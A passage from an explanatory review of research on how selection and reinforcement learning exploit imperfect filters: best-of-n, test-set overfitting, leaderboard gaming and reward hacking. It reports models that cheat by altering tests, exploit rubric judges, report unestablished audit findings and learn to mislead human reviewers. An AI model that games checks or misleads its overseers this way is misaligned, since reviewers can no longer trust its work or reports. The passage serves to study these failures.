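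gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*M*)).

More selection is therefore useful only up to a divergence of about log *M*. For best-of-n, the useful number of proposals grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain grows very slowly, and going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the imitations on up to 300,000 comparisons. The shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

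Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write that quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but their theorem allows four outcomes. As *n* grows, quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score among the lowest-scoring proposals and among the highest-scoring ones. Quality can improve and then decline only if it rises with the score among the lowest-scoring proposals and falls with it among the highest-scoring ones.

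The winner's expected quality can change direction more than once as the number of proposals grows. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues rules this out for any bounded measure of quality, but that is too broad. It does hold if quality changes direction no more than once along the ranking. Suppose instead that proposals are bad in the bottom half of the ranking, good from the 50th to the 90th percentile, bad from there to the 99.9th, and good in the top 0.1%. The winner is then good 40% of the time with one proposal, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 99% with 5,000. Someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the later recovery. Real rankings may seldom look like this, but a single turning point is an assumption to check.

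In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score accurate except at the top, where they reversed the relationship between score and quality. When the reversal covers only the top 5% of answers, the highest-scoring proposal is more likely than not to fall in that range once there are 14 proposals. At about 50 proposals, soft best-of-n gave answers about 10% better than best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks a proposal at random with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, so the top scorer is the most likely choice but not a certain one.

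They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell as the number of answers to choose from grew. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best to ignore its scores and pick an answer at random. Their method for finding the best number of answers needs a sample with both true quality scores and the ranker's scores, because the ranker's scores keep rising after true quality peaks.

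Wahi argues that an imperfect score does not always cause a decline. If a scorer gives every proposal ten points too many, all its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the proposals correctly. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so more proposals can only help. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the order. Whether a decline occurs depends on where in the ranking the mistakes are and how common the affected proposals are.

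Wahi illustrates this with a generator that has only five possible outputs:

| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates the two rarest outputs. The average quality of a single proposal is 0.31. Choosing the one score A rates highest out of eight raises this to 0.68, because the winner is usually *c*. Average quality falls to 0.29 with 100 proposals and approaches 0.10 as the rare output *e* wins more often. Score B is almost entirely accurate, but it gives the highest score to *a*, which is worthless and makes up half of all proposals. Average quality drops to 0.18 with two proposals and keeps falling. The rarer an overrated output is, the more proposals it takes for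 the error to lower average quality, so a small search may not reveal it.

### What small searches can reveal about large ones

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, explain these differences with the ROC curve, a standard way to describe a filter with an adjustable threshold. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of good proposals that pass against the share of bad ones. The strictest thresholds are near the origin, where almost nothing passes. As the threshold falls, the point on the curve moves up and to the right until everything passes.

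For a single problem, the accuracy of best-of-n with unlimited proposals depends on the slope of the curve near the origin, as Dorner and colleagues show. The slope there is the ratio between the rates at which good and bad proposals reach the very top scores. With *b* for the base rate, the limit is

*b* × slope / (*b* × slope + 1 − *b*).

This is the earlier formula for precision, with the slope replacing the ratio of the two pass rates. If 20% of proposals are good, a slope of 16 gives an eventual accuracy of 80%. A slope of 1 gives 20%, so the extra work achieves nothing. A slope of 0.25 gives 6%, which is worse than choosing at random.

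Dorner and colleagues compare best-of-*n* with rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps making proposals until one scores above a threshold. For the same average number of proposals, rejection sampling is more accurate, presumably because it can stop once a proposal scores high enough, while best-of-*n* always makes all *n* proposals. They prove that the accuracies of the two methods converge as the threshold and the number of proposals increase without limit. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems agreed with the theory.

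A pass-or-fail verdict offers no stricter threshold. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* and find that beyond a certain point, accuracy levels off and stays there. So a test suite that only passes or fails programs can limit accuracy, as in the earlier measurements of code generation, but it does not produce the decline that a graded score can.

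Dorner and colleagues show that performance with few proposals generally cannot predict performance with many. Two rankers can have identical ROC curves except in the corner that contains the highest-rated 0.001% of proposals. With 100 proposals, the chance that any fall in that corner is only 0.1%, so the two rankers would look the same in almost every trial. With a million proposals, the winner nearly always comes from that corner, and one ranker might choose the best proposals available while the other chooses artefacts. A million proposals include ten from that corner on average, so checking it takes a very large sample from the generator but only about ten careful judgements of quality.

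## How much does a generator gain by learning from rejections?

Suppose a generator can make 1,024 different proposals, all of them bad, and the filter wrongly accepts exactly one. A generator that picks at random each time needs 1,024 tries on average to get that one accepted. If each verdict ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, ten verdicts would be enough to find it, because 1,024 is two to the power of ten. But if a rejection rules out only the rejected proposal, even a generator that never repeats a proposal needs about 512 tries on average, half as many as picking at random.

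These cases differ in how much each verdict reveals. In a number-guessing game where the answer is "higher" or "lower", a good guess makes both answers equally likely, so either one eliminates half of the remaining numbers and provides one bit of information. A filter that rejects 1,023 out of 1,024 proposals is almost certain to reject the first one, so that rejection provides only about 0.0014 bits about where the blind spot is.

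*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a limit on how much any strategy can gain from feedback. If any proposal chosen in advance has a probability of at most β of being a false acceptance, then after *b* bits of feedback the probability for the next proposal is at most 2ᵇβ. In the example, five yes-or-no verdicts can raise the chance of hitting the blind spot from 1 in 1,024 to at most 1 in 32. The limit does not depend on the generator's intentions, and a process with no aim gains as much as a deliberate cheat if it responds to the same feedback in the same way.

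A generator learns more from a rejection that comes with a reason than from a bare verdict. Suppose a plan involves ten yes-or-no choices, giving 1,024 possible plans, and the reviewer accepts only one of them. If every rejection names one choice to change, an assistant that starts at random has five choices to correct on average, so it needs six submissions on average and never more than eleven. A user who tells a planning assistant what to fix provides this kind of feedback, usually with good results. The search is just as fast when the one plan that passes is a bad plan whose flaws the reviewer misses.

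Even when a generator learns almost nothing from rejections, it can learn from acceptances. Over 10,240 tries, a random generator hits a blind spot of this size ten times on average. A generator that finds the blind spot by luck and then repeats the proposal that worked gets about 9,200 acceptances. Its first bad acceptance comes no sooner than the random generator's, but every try after that produces another.

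### Repeating whatever passed

In phage display, the search for sticky peptides discussed earlier, the viruses that stick multiply before the next round, so the search repeats what worked on a large scale. In a simple model of this process, a generator produces a large batch of proposals, runs them through a filter, and makes the next batch in the proportions that passed. Each round multiplies the share of every type by its pass probability, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After *k* rounds, the shares are the same as if every proposal had to pass the filter *k* times in a row, but the generator can continue for hundreds of rounds because it refills the batch each time.

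The example here is the earlier mix of plans, in the version where the filter passes 95% of evasive plans, 90% of good ones and 1% of plainly bad ones.

| Rounds | Good | Plainly bad | Evasive | Acceptance rate for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 55% |
| 1 | 97.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 89% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% | 90% |
| 50 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 91% |
| 76 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 93% |
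| 100 | 21% | 0% | 79% | 94% |
| 150 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 95% |

As with repeated readings, the bad share falls at first and then rises. The evasive plans become as common as the good ones after about 76 rounds and eventually dominate. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement throughout, because in this model each round raises it by the variance of the pass probabilities divided by their average.

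The type with the highest pass probability comes to dominate the generator's output, whatever its value. If the evasive plans pass 80% of the time, as in the original example, their share drops to 0.5% after ten rounds and 0.005% after fifty, so the generator ends up making almost only good plans. The difference between a 95% and an 80% pass probability has little effect in a single reading, but over many rounds it determines which type the generator learns to produce.

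Being rare does little to hold a type back. The time it takes an evasive type to draw level with the good one is

log(good share / evasive share) / log(evasive pass probability / good pass probability),

using the shares at the start. If one plan in a million were evasive, instead of one in a hundred, drawing level would take about 246 rounds instead of 76. Making the type 10,000 times rarer only triples the time. In best-of-*n*, by contrast, a type that is 10,000 times rarer has a maximum chance of winning that is 10,000 times smaller.

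A type has to appear before the generator can repeat it, however. In batches of 1,000, a one-in-a-million type is nearly always absent from the first batch, and in this model it then can't appear later. The model also leaves out much of the reinforcement learning of language models, where rewarding one answer changes the probability of many others.

### Learning the quirks of a test set

Statisticians have worked out the gain from learning in detail for one kind of filter, a fixed set of test examples. Data scientists usually score a predictive model on examples kept out of its training, called a test set or holdout set. The score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on new examples as long as nobody used the test set to choose the model. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when people choose later models based on earlier scores. This filter's blind spots come from which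 examples happen to be in the test set.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are pure chance, so no method can be right more than 50% of the time on new questions. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The scores will have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best will be about 51.6%.

Now suppose this person learns only whether each set scored above or below half. They keep the sets that scored above half, reverse every answer in the others, and take a majority vote on each question. The 1,000 sets now average about 50.4% correct. The vote adds up these small advantages while most of the random errors cancel out, so the combined answers score about 60%. Reaching 60% by luck with a single random set would take more than 10⁸⁸ tries. On new questions, the combined answers would still score 50%.

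| Random sets submitted | Best single score | Score of the combined answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

If *k* is the number of sets and *m* the number of questions, the best single score exceeds the truth by at most about √(log *k* / 2*m*). The combined score exceeds it by about √(*k*/*m*)/π, as long as the excess is small. Quadrupling *k* doubles √*k*, but *k* must be raised to the fourth power to double √(log *k*).

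*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a version of this procedure to test how well competition leaderboards resist exploitation. That version discards the sets that score below half instead of reversing them, and it would give about 57% in the example.

An analyst can get a similar result without trying to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 possible predictors of a yes-or-no label, none of them actually related to it. The analyst kept predictors that seemed related to the label in both the training data and the test set, combined the 500 strongest, and scored the result on the same test set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Selecting promising variables and combining them is a common way to build a model, and the analyst's only mistake was to use the test set both to select the variables and to score the model.

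Another measure of the gain is how much larger the test set must be. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), compares the sizes needed to keep every estimate within a fixed error. If the analyst fixes all *k* models in advance, the size grows with log *k*. If the analyst can learn from exact scores, it grows in proportion to *k*. Adding suitable random noise to each score reduces this to roughly √*k*. Ignoring smaller factors, going from 1,000 models to a million therefore requires a test set about twice as large with models fixed in advance, 1,000 times as large with exact scores, and a little over 30 times as large with noisy scores.

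Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can do much better than √*k* in the worst case. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (Dinur, Stemmer and colleagues, 2023) shows that this limit also holds for a scoring system that starts with a complete description of the population but can keep only a limited summary of it, so the limit is not due only to a shortage of examples.

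The damage does not require many rounds of adaptation. *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) shows that when the estimates follow a normal distribution, the worst-case squared error over *k* questions grows in proportion to √*k*, even if the organiser adds the best possible noise. An analyst can cause an error of that order by fixing the first *k* − 1 questions in advance and adapting only the last. The majority vote also adapts only once, since the person chooses all 1,000 random sets before seeing any verdict.

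### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a leaderboard that changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score, and the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better. Few verdicts are therefore informative. Among 1,000 random sets of answers, the *j*-th has a 1/*j* chance of being the best so far, so even with no margin, the record changes only about seven times on average.

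Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best score on the Ladder is at most proportional to the cube root of log(*km*)/*m*, however contestants adapt their submissions. No leaderboard can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log *k*/*m*). In their simulation with 4,000 test labels, the majority vote produced a large error on a leaderboard that released nearly exact scores and a small error on the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on predicting photograph quality, and the Ladder ranked the contestants almost exactly as the original leaderboard had.

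The reusable holdout by Dwork and colleagues compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added, and it stops returning results after a set number of these discrepancies. In the simulation with meaningless predictors, this prevented the false accuracy of 63%. When 20 of the predictors did carry information about the label, the analyst still built a good model.

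### Why real benchmarks have held up

In practice, tests that researchers have used for years have proved more reliable than the worst case would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a wide range of existing models on new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks in which programs identify what is in a photograph. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. The team collected the new images by following the original procedures as closely as they could.

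Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each percentage point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, while one of the oldest lost 12.5. If researchers had been learning the quirks of the old images, the newest models should have lost the most.

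The new images were probably a little harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, using different rules for how many people had to agree on the label. The models' average accuracy was about 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. The paper notes that every model may still have suffered a roughly equal penalty. A harder test can also exaggerate the differences between very accurate models, so these results could hide some mild overfitting.

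Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner comparison. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which determines the scores that contestants see, and a private part, which determines the winners. When the split is random, both parts are equally hard, so a systematic drop in scores on the private part is a sign of overfitting. In 2015, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues cited these competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no overfitting.

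Even among the top submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or non-random splits. Contestants had plenty of chances to learn from their scores. Among competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions received 35,247 and had only 696 public test items. But each team saw only part of this feedback, and most teams were presumably trying to build a good model rather than reconstruct the answers.

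Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why ordinary use does so little harm. People who react only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, adds that competing models tend to make similar predictions. If two models give the same answer to nearly every question, choosing between them reveals little about the test. According to the textbook, these two reasons are probably not the whole explanation.

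The first habit may offer less protection when a benchmark reports many scores. A model can then set a record for mathematics, for coding, or for a weighted average of the two, so records are more frequent and reveal more. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the required test size still grows with log *k* for any fixed number of criteria, but grows with √*k* again once the number of criteria is proportional to log *k*.

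Allouah and Duchi also tried to win four public language-model benchmarks by luck. They submitted random rules for choosing which of two existing models should answer each question, then combined the rules that looked best by majority vote. The result was a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened 95% of the time on average when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, the average was 49%, ranging from 1% to 76% between benchmarks. These were deliberate attempts with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

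### Automated researchers

AI agents can run many more experiments than people and may follow fewer of the habits that protect benchmarks from overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude eight machine-learning tasks, from classifying images to training small language models. Some agents saw the exact score of each model they built, while others learned only whether it beat their previous best. The second group did as well or better, so the exact scores seem to have added little that a good researcher needed.

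This also makes the agents' results easier to trust. With 50 submissions, about 14 million possible histories lead to a seventh improvement, which is equivalent to 24 bits of feedback. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh.

The agents did overfit when they had direct access to the examples used for scoring and were told to maximise the score at all costs. Of the 102 improved models, 38 scored over 10% better on those examples than on fresh ones. The advantage disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the models from a description of at most a few dozen words, without seeing the examples. A description that short can convey a general method but not thousands of accidental details. The instructions probably affected how hard the agents exploited the scoring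 examples, but they could exploit them so much because they had direct access.

Other automated searches have a mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies programs that tune a model's settings to raise its score on a validation set. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. In the rest, the extra tuning led the program to choose a worse model than one it had already found. Neural networks were more prone to this than most of the simpler models. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that repeatedly modified themselves and checked the result on a fixed benchmark often adopted changes that were not real improvements. People do something similar by hand, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning settings on the test set itself is common practice.

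### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A high score on a much-used leaderboard can mislead even if nobody has learned anything from earlier verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

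This is best-of-*n* with *n* = 27. Singh and colleagues showed that luck alone can change a model's rank. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is for a 95% interval, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would be overrated by about 22 points on average.

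Companies normally test versions that differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The paper is inconsistent about how much a company can expect to gain. Its summary of a simulation gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty.

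The companies could also learn from the site, because its visitors supply questions and votes that developers can train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, and submitting more private versions gave a company more of it. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. When its share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

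Some of that gain may reflect better answers to the kinds of questions people ask. But the same training brought only limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to the Arena. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete there, and they disclose this. They could not observe how much Arena data the leading companies used in training, so the experiment measures only how much a company could gain.

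## Does training against a filter inherit its errors or amplify them?

Reinforcement learning uses a filter's decisions to change the generator. A language model writes several answers to each question, and the filter gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training program subtracts the average reward for that question, then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the filter accepts all the answers to a question, or none of them, the model learns nothing from that question. Over hundreds of rounds, the model's answers pass more often, much as the batches of plans did in the previous section.

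Suppose 20% of the answers a filter accepts are wrong before training. If the share is still 20% after training, the model has inherited the filter's errors, and if it is higher, training has amplified them. Researchers have reported both outcomes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of training against faulty filters and conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a filter errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors.

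### Why the mix might not change

The theoretical case for inheritance starts from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, *r*(*y*) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

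The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured the strength of best-of-*n* selection earlier. Apart from a constant, a little more probability on answer *y* is worth *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). At the optimum this value must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would still help. Solving for π(*y*) gives

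π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer has the same reward, so training multiplies them all by the same factor. If a right answer was four times as likely as a wrong one that also passes, it is still four times as likely after training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this known result as the baseline for their experiments.

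Here is what it implies for one question and a filter that accepts every right answer:

| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Bad share of accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% | 6% |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% | 33% |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.01% | 20% | 99.9% |

The bad share of accepted answers stays at 20%, but the miss rate climbs to nearly 100%. As with the better generator earlier, the miss rate rises because nearly all the wrong answers the filter would catch are gone, not because the filter is laxer. A rising miss rate after training therefore doesn't by itself show amplification. The most heavily trained model in the table gives on its first try roughly what the starting model would have given by trying until something passed, so it has the same ceiling on accuracy.

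Pooling questions of different difficulty can also make errors look amplified when they are not. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, 13% of the answers accepted on the first attempt were wrong. If training continued until every answer passed, hard problems would contribute as many accepted answers as easy ones, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong would rise to 44%, even though it had not changed on any single problem. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would add nearly six percentage points to the pooled share in their experiment, so they average the share over questions instead.

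The result also requires the accepted answers to be equally likely to pass. If an evasive plan passes 95% of the time and a good one 90%, the optimum multiplies the odds of the evasive plan against the good one by exp(0.05/β). This factor is 1.65 when β is 0.1 and about 150 when β is 0.01. With a light penalty, training can therefore greatly enlarge a small difference in pass probability, as many rounds of copying did in the previous section.

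### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

A filter whose mistakes are pure slips gives the model nothing to imitate. Let *p* be the miss rate, as before, and *f* the chance of wrongly rejecting a good answer, and suppose neither depends on anything else about the answer. A good answer earns 1 − *f* on average and a bad one earns *p*. Training responds to the difference,

1 − *p* − *f*,

because subtracting the average reward removes whatever good and bad answers have in common. With a miss rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, the difference is 0.7, so the model learns in the right direction from a signal 70% as strong. At zero it learns nothing useful, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers.

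Models can learn from weak signals. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces the difference to 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

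This tolerance varies a good deal. In the same series, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula implies only slower learning. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. That study fixed the amount of training and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning, because the optimum multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp((1 − *p* − *f*)/β) instead of exp(1/β). If β is 0.5 and the model starts at 20% accuracy, a perfect filter raises it to 65%. A filter that gets 30% of verdicts wrong in each direction raises it to 36%, however long training continues.

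Some of the encouraging results also deserve less weight. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were random, compared with 29 points when they were correct. Llama models and OLMo2 improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Whatever the explanation, a good score for this model on this benchmark is weak evidence of how well a noisy filter worked.

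### Leaky tests that did little harm

Errors in software tests are systematic rather than random, so they do not average out during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect the model.

Zhang trained five pairs of identical models for 400 steps each on the same 250 exercises from MBPP, one of the two sets of programming exercises that Stroebl and colleagues used. One model in each pair was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate, automatically generated set of about 105. The training was otherwise the same. Zhang then tested both models on new exercises, using the larger kind of test set.

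The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points, but on new exercises the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.2 points better. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference below 1.5 points as negligible, and the upper end of the estimate was 0.75 points. Results for two other families of small models were within the same margin.

Several other findings suggest that training inherits the filter's errors. The share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances was already at its long-run level in the first steps of training. It then stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third, and it still did not grow in a continuation to 800 steps. The models already wrote the same wrong answers before training. Zhang also drew 16 programs per exercise before training and counted those that passed only the original tests. These counts predicted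 well where false acceptances would occur later, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Zhang's training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the earlier derivation did not guarantee this outcome. The models were small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short, so a longer or larger run might give a different result. Zhang audited all 2,821 apparent false acceptances from the main experiment and found that 48% were wrong programs. Most of the rest reflected faults in the stricter tests or were uncertain cases. Training on leaky tests reduced the models' skill only slightly, but anyone relying on the original tests to decide which programs to use would still have accepted the wrong ones.

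### Mistakes a model can learn to cause

Training may amplify a filter's errors when they depend on some feature of the answer. If a filter accepts any wrong answer with a certain feature, the model can raise its reward by adding that feature to every answer, without solving any problems. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the model produces the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

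Egashira and colleagues (2026), whose experiments the survey draws on, built arithmetic tasks with such errors planted in the filter. The damage depended on the product of how often the starting model produced the feature that triggered the error and how much that feature raised the reward. With one planted error, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% for a clean filter. With another, it levelled off at 64%. A third error took effect only half the time, and the model never came to exploit it. The first result is incompatible with inheritance, because when a filter accepts every right answer, pure reweighting can only make right answers more common.

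A fault that is rare at the start can still take over, but this is far from certain. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave six models example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by altering the tests, then trained the models with a reward they could earn by cheating this way. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real accuracy collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models found the cheat. In another experiment in the survey, ten runs used the same AI judge, and five ended with the model giving almost only one kind of worthless answer, so an average over such runs would describe neither half well.

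These experiments used planted errors, cheats that an unguarded setup allowed, or a judge with an unusually crude weakness. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more ordinary arrangement. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, was fairly weak, and the other, GPT-OSS-120B, was much more accurate.

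Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as incorrect if three stronger models from different companies all rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Incorrect share of newly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
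| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in medicine was about the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On the starting model's answers, the weak judge made two to four times as many false acceptances as the strong one. During training it made about seven times as many, so the error rates measured beforehand understated the difference between the judges. The three stronger models may share some of the judges' mistakes, in which case the true figures would be higher.

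These percentages refer only to new credits, so they could rise even if the model got no better at exploiting the judge. A model probably learns to meet the easy criteria first, and once honest improvements run out, a larger share of any further credits will be false, as in the earlier case of a search that exhausts its good proposals. The kinds of error also stayed almost the same throughout training and were similar for both judges, so the model seems to have multiplied the weak judge's existing kinds of error without discovering new ones.

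The answers also got worse, which running out of honest improvements would not explain. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Because a rubric gives graded scores, training against it resembles choosing the highest-rated proposal, where quality can fall as selection becomes stricter. The decline could therefore come from very strong selection alone, but it goes further than the harmless inflation that Zhang observed.

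On 78% of prompts, strong AI judges comparing whole answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong judge. A judge can't penalise a fault the rubric leaves out, even if it applies the rubric perfectly. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

Developers of much stronger models have had similar trouble. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that graded each investigation separately. Under both, the auditor learned to report findings it had not properly established.

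### People as the filter

An early experiment showed a similar effect on human reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates people's judgements. The models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. They did not know which version of the model had produced it, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

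| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests per exercise | 30% | 48% |

The figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained model was not attempting harder ones. Overall, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained models' answers, but those answers were hardly more likely to be right. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

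The model was trained on a substitute that was easier to obtain than the reviewers' verdicts, but what it learned also helped it pass human review. For programs, the substitute was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly wrote a few simple tests. The substitute's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with a reviewer's, close to the 0.63 between two reviewers.

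Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the same 250 questions. These models became more accurate, and reviewers' miss rates rose much less. Most of the damage therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The higher miss rates do not show whether the models inherited or amplified the reviewers' errors, because a miss rate can rise from 6% to 33% when training only reweights what the starting model already produced (see the first table in this section). The lack of progress on accuracy is more informative. It suggests that these rewards were much better at telling persuasive answers from unpersuasive ones than right answers from wrong ones. The models were older ones with 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers worked under time limits, so the exact percentages are unlikely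 to apply to current models or to experts with more time.

### When many questions share the same error

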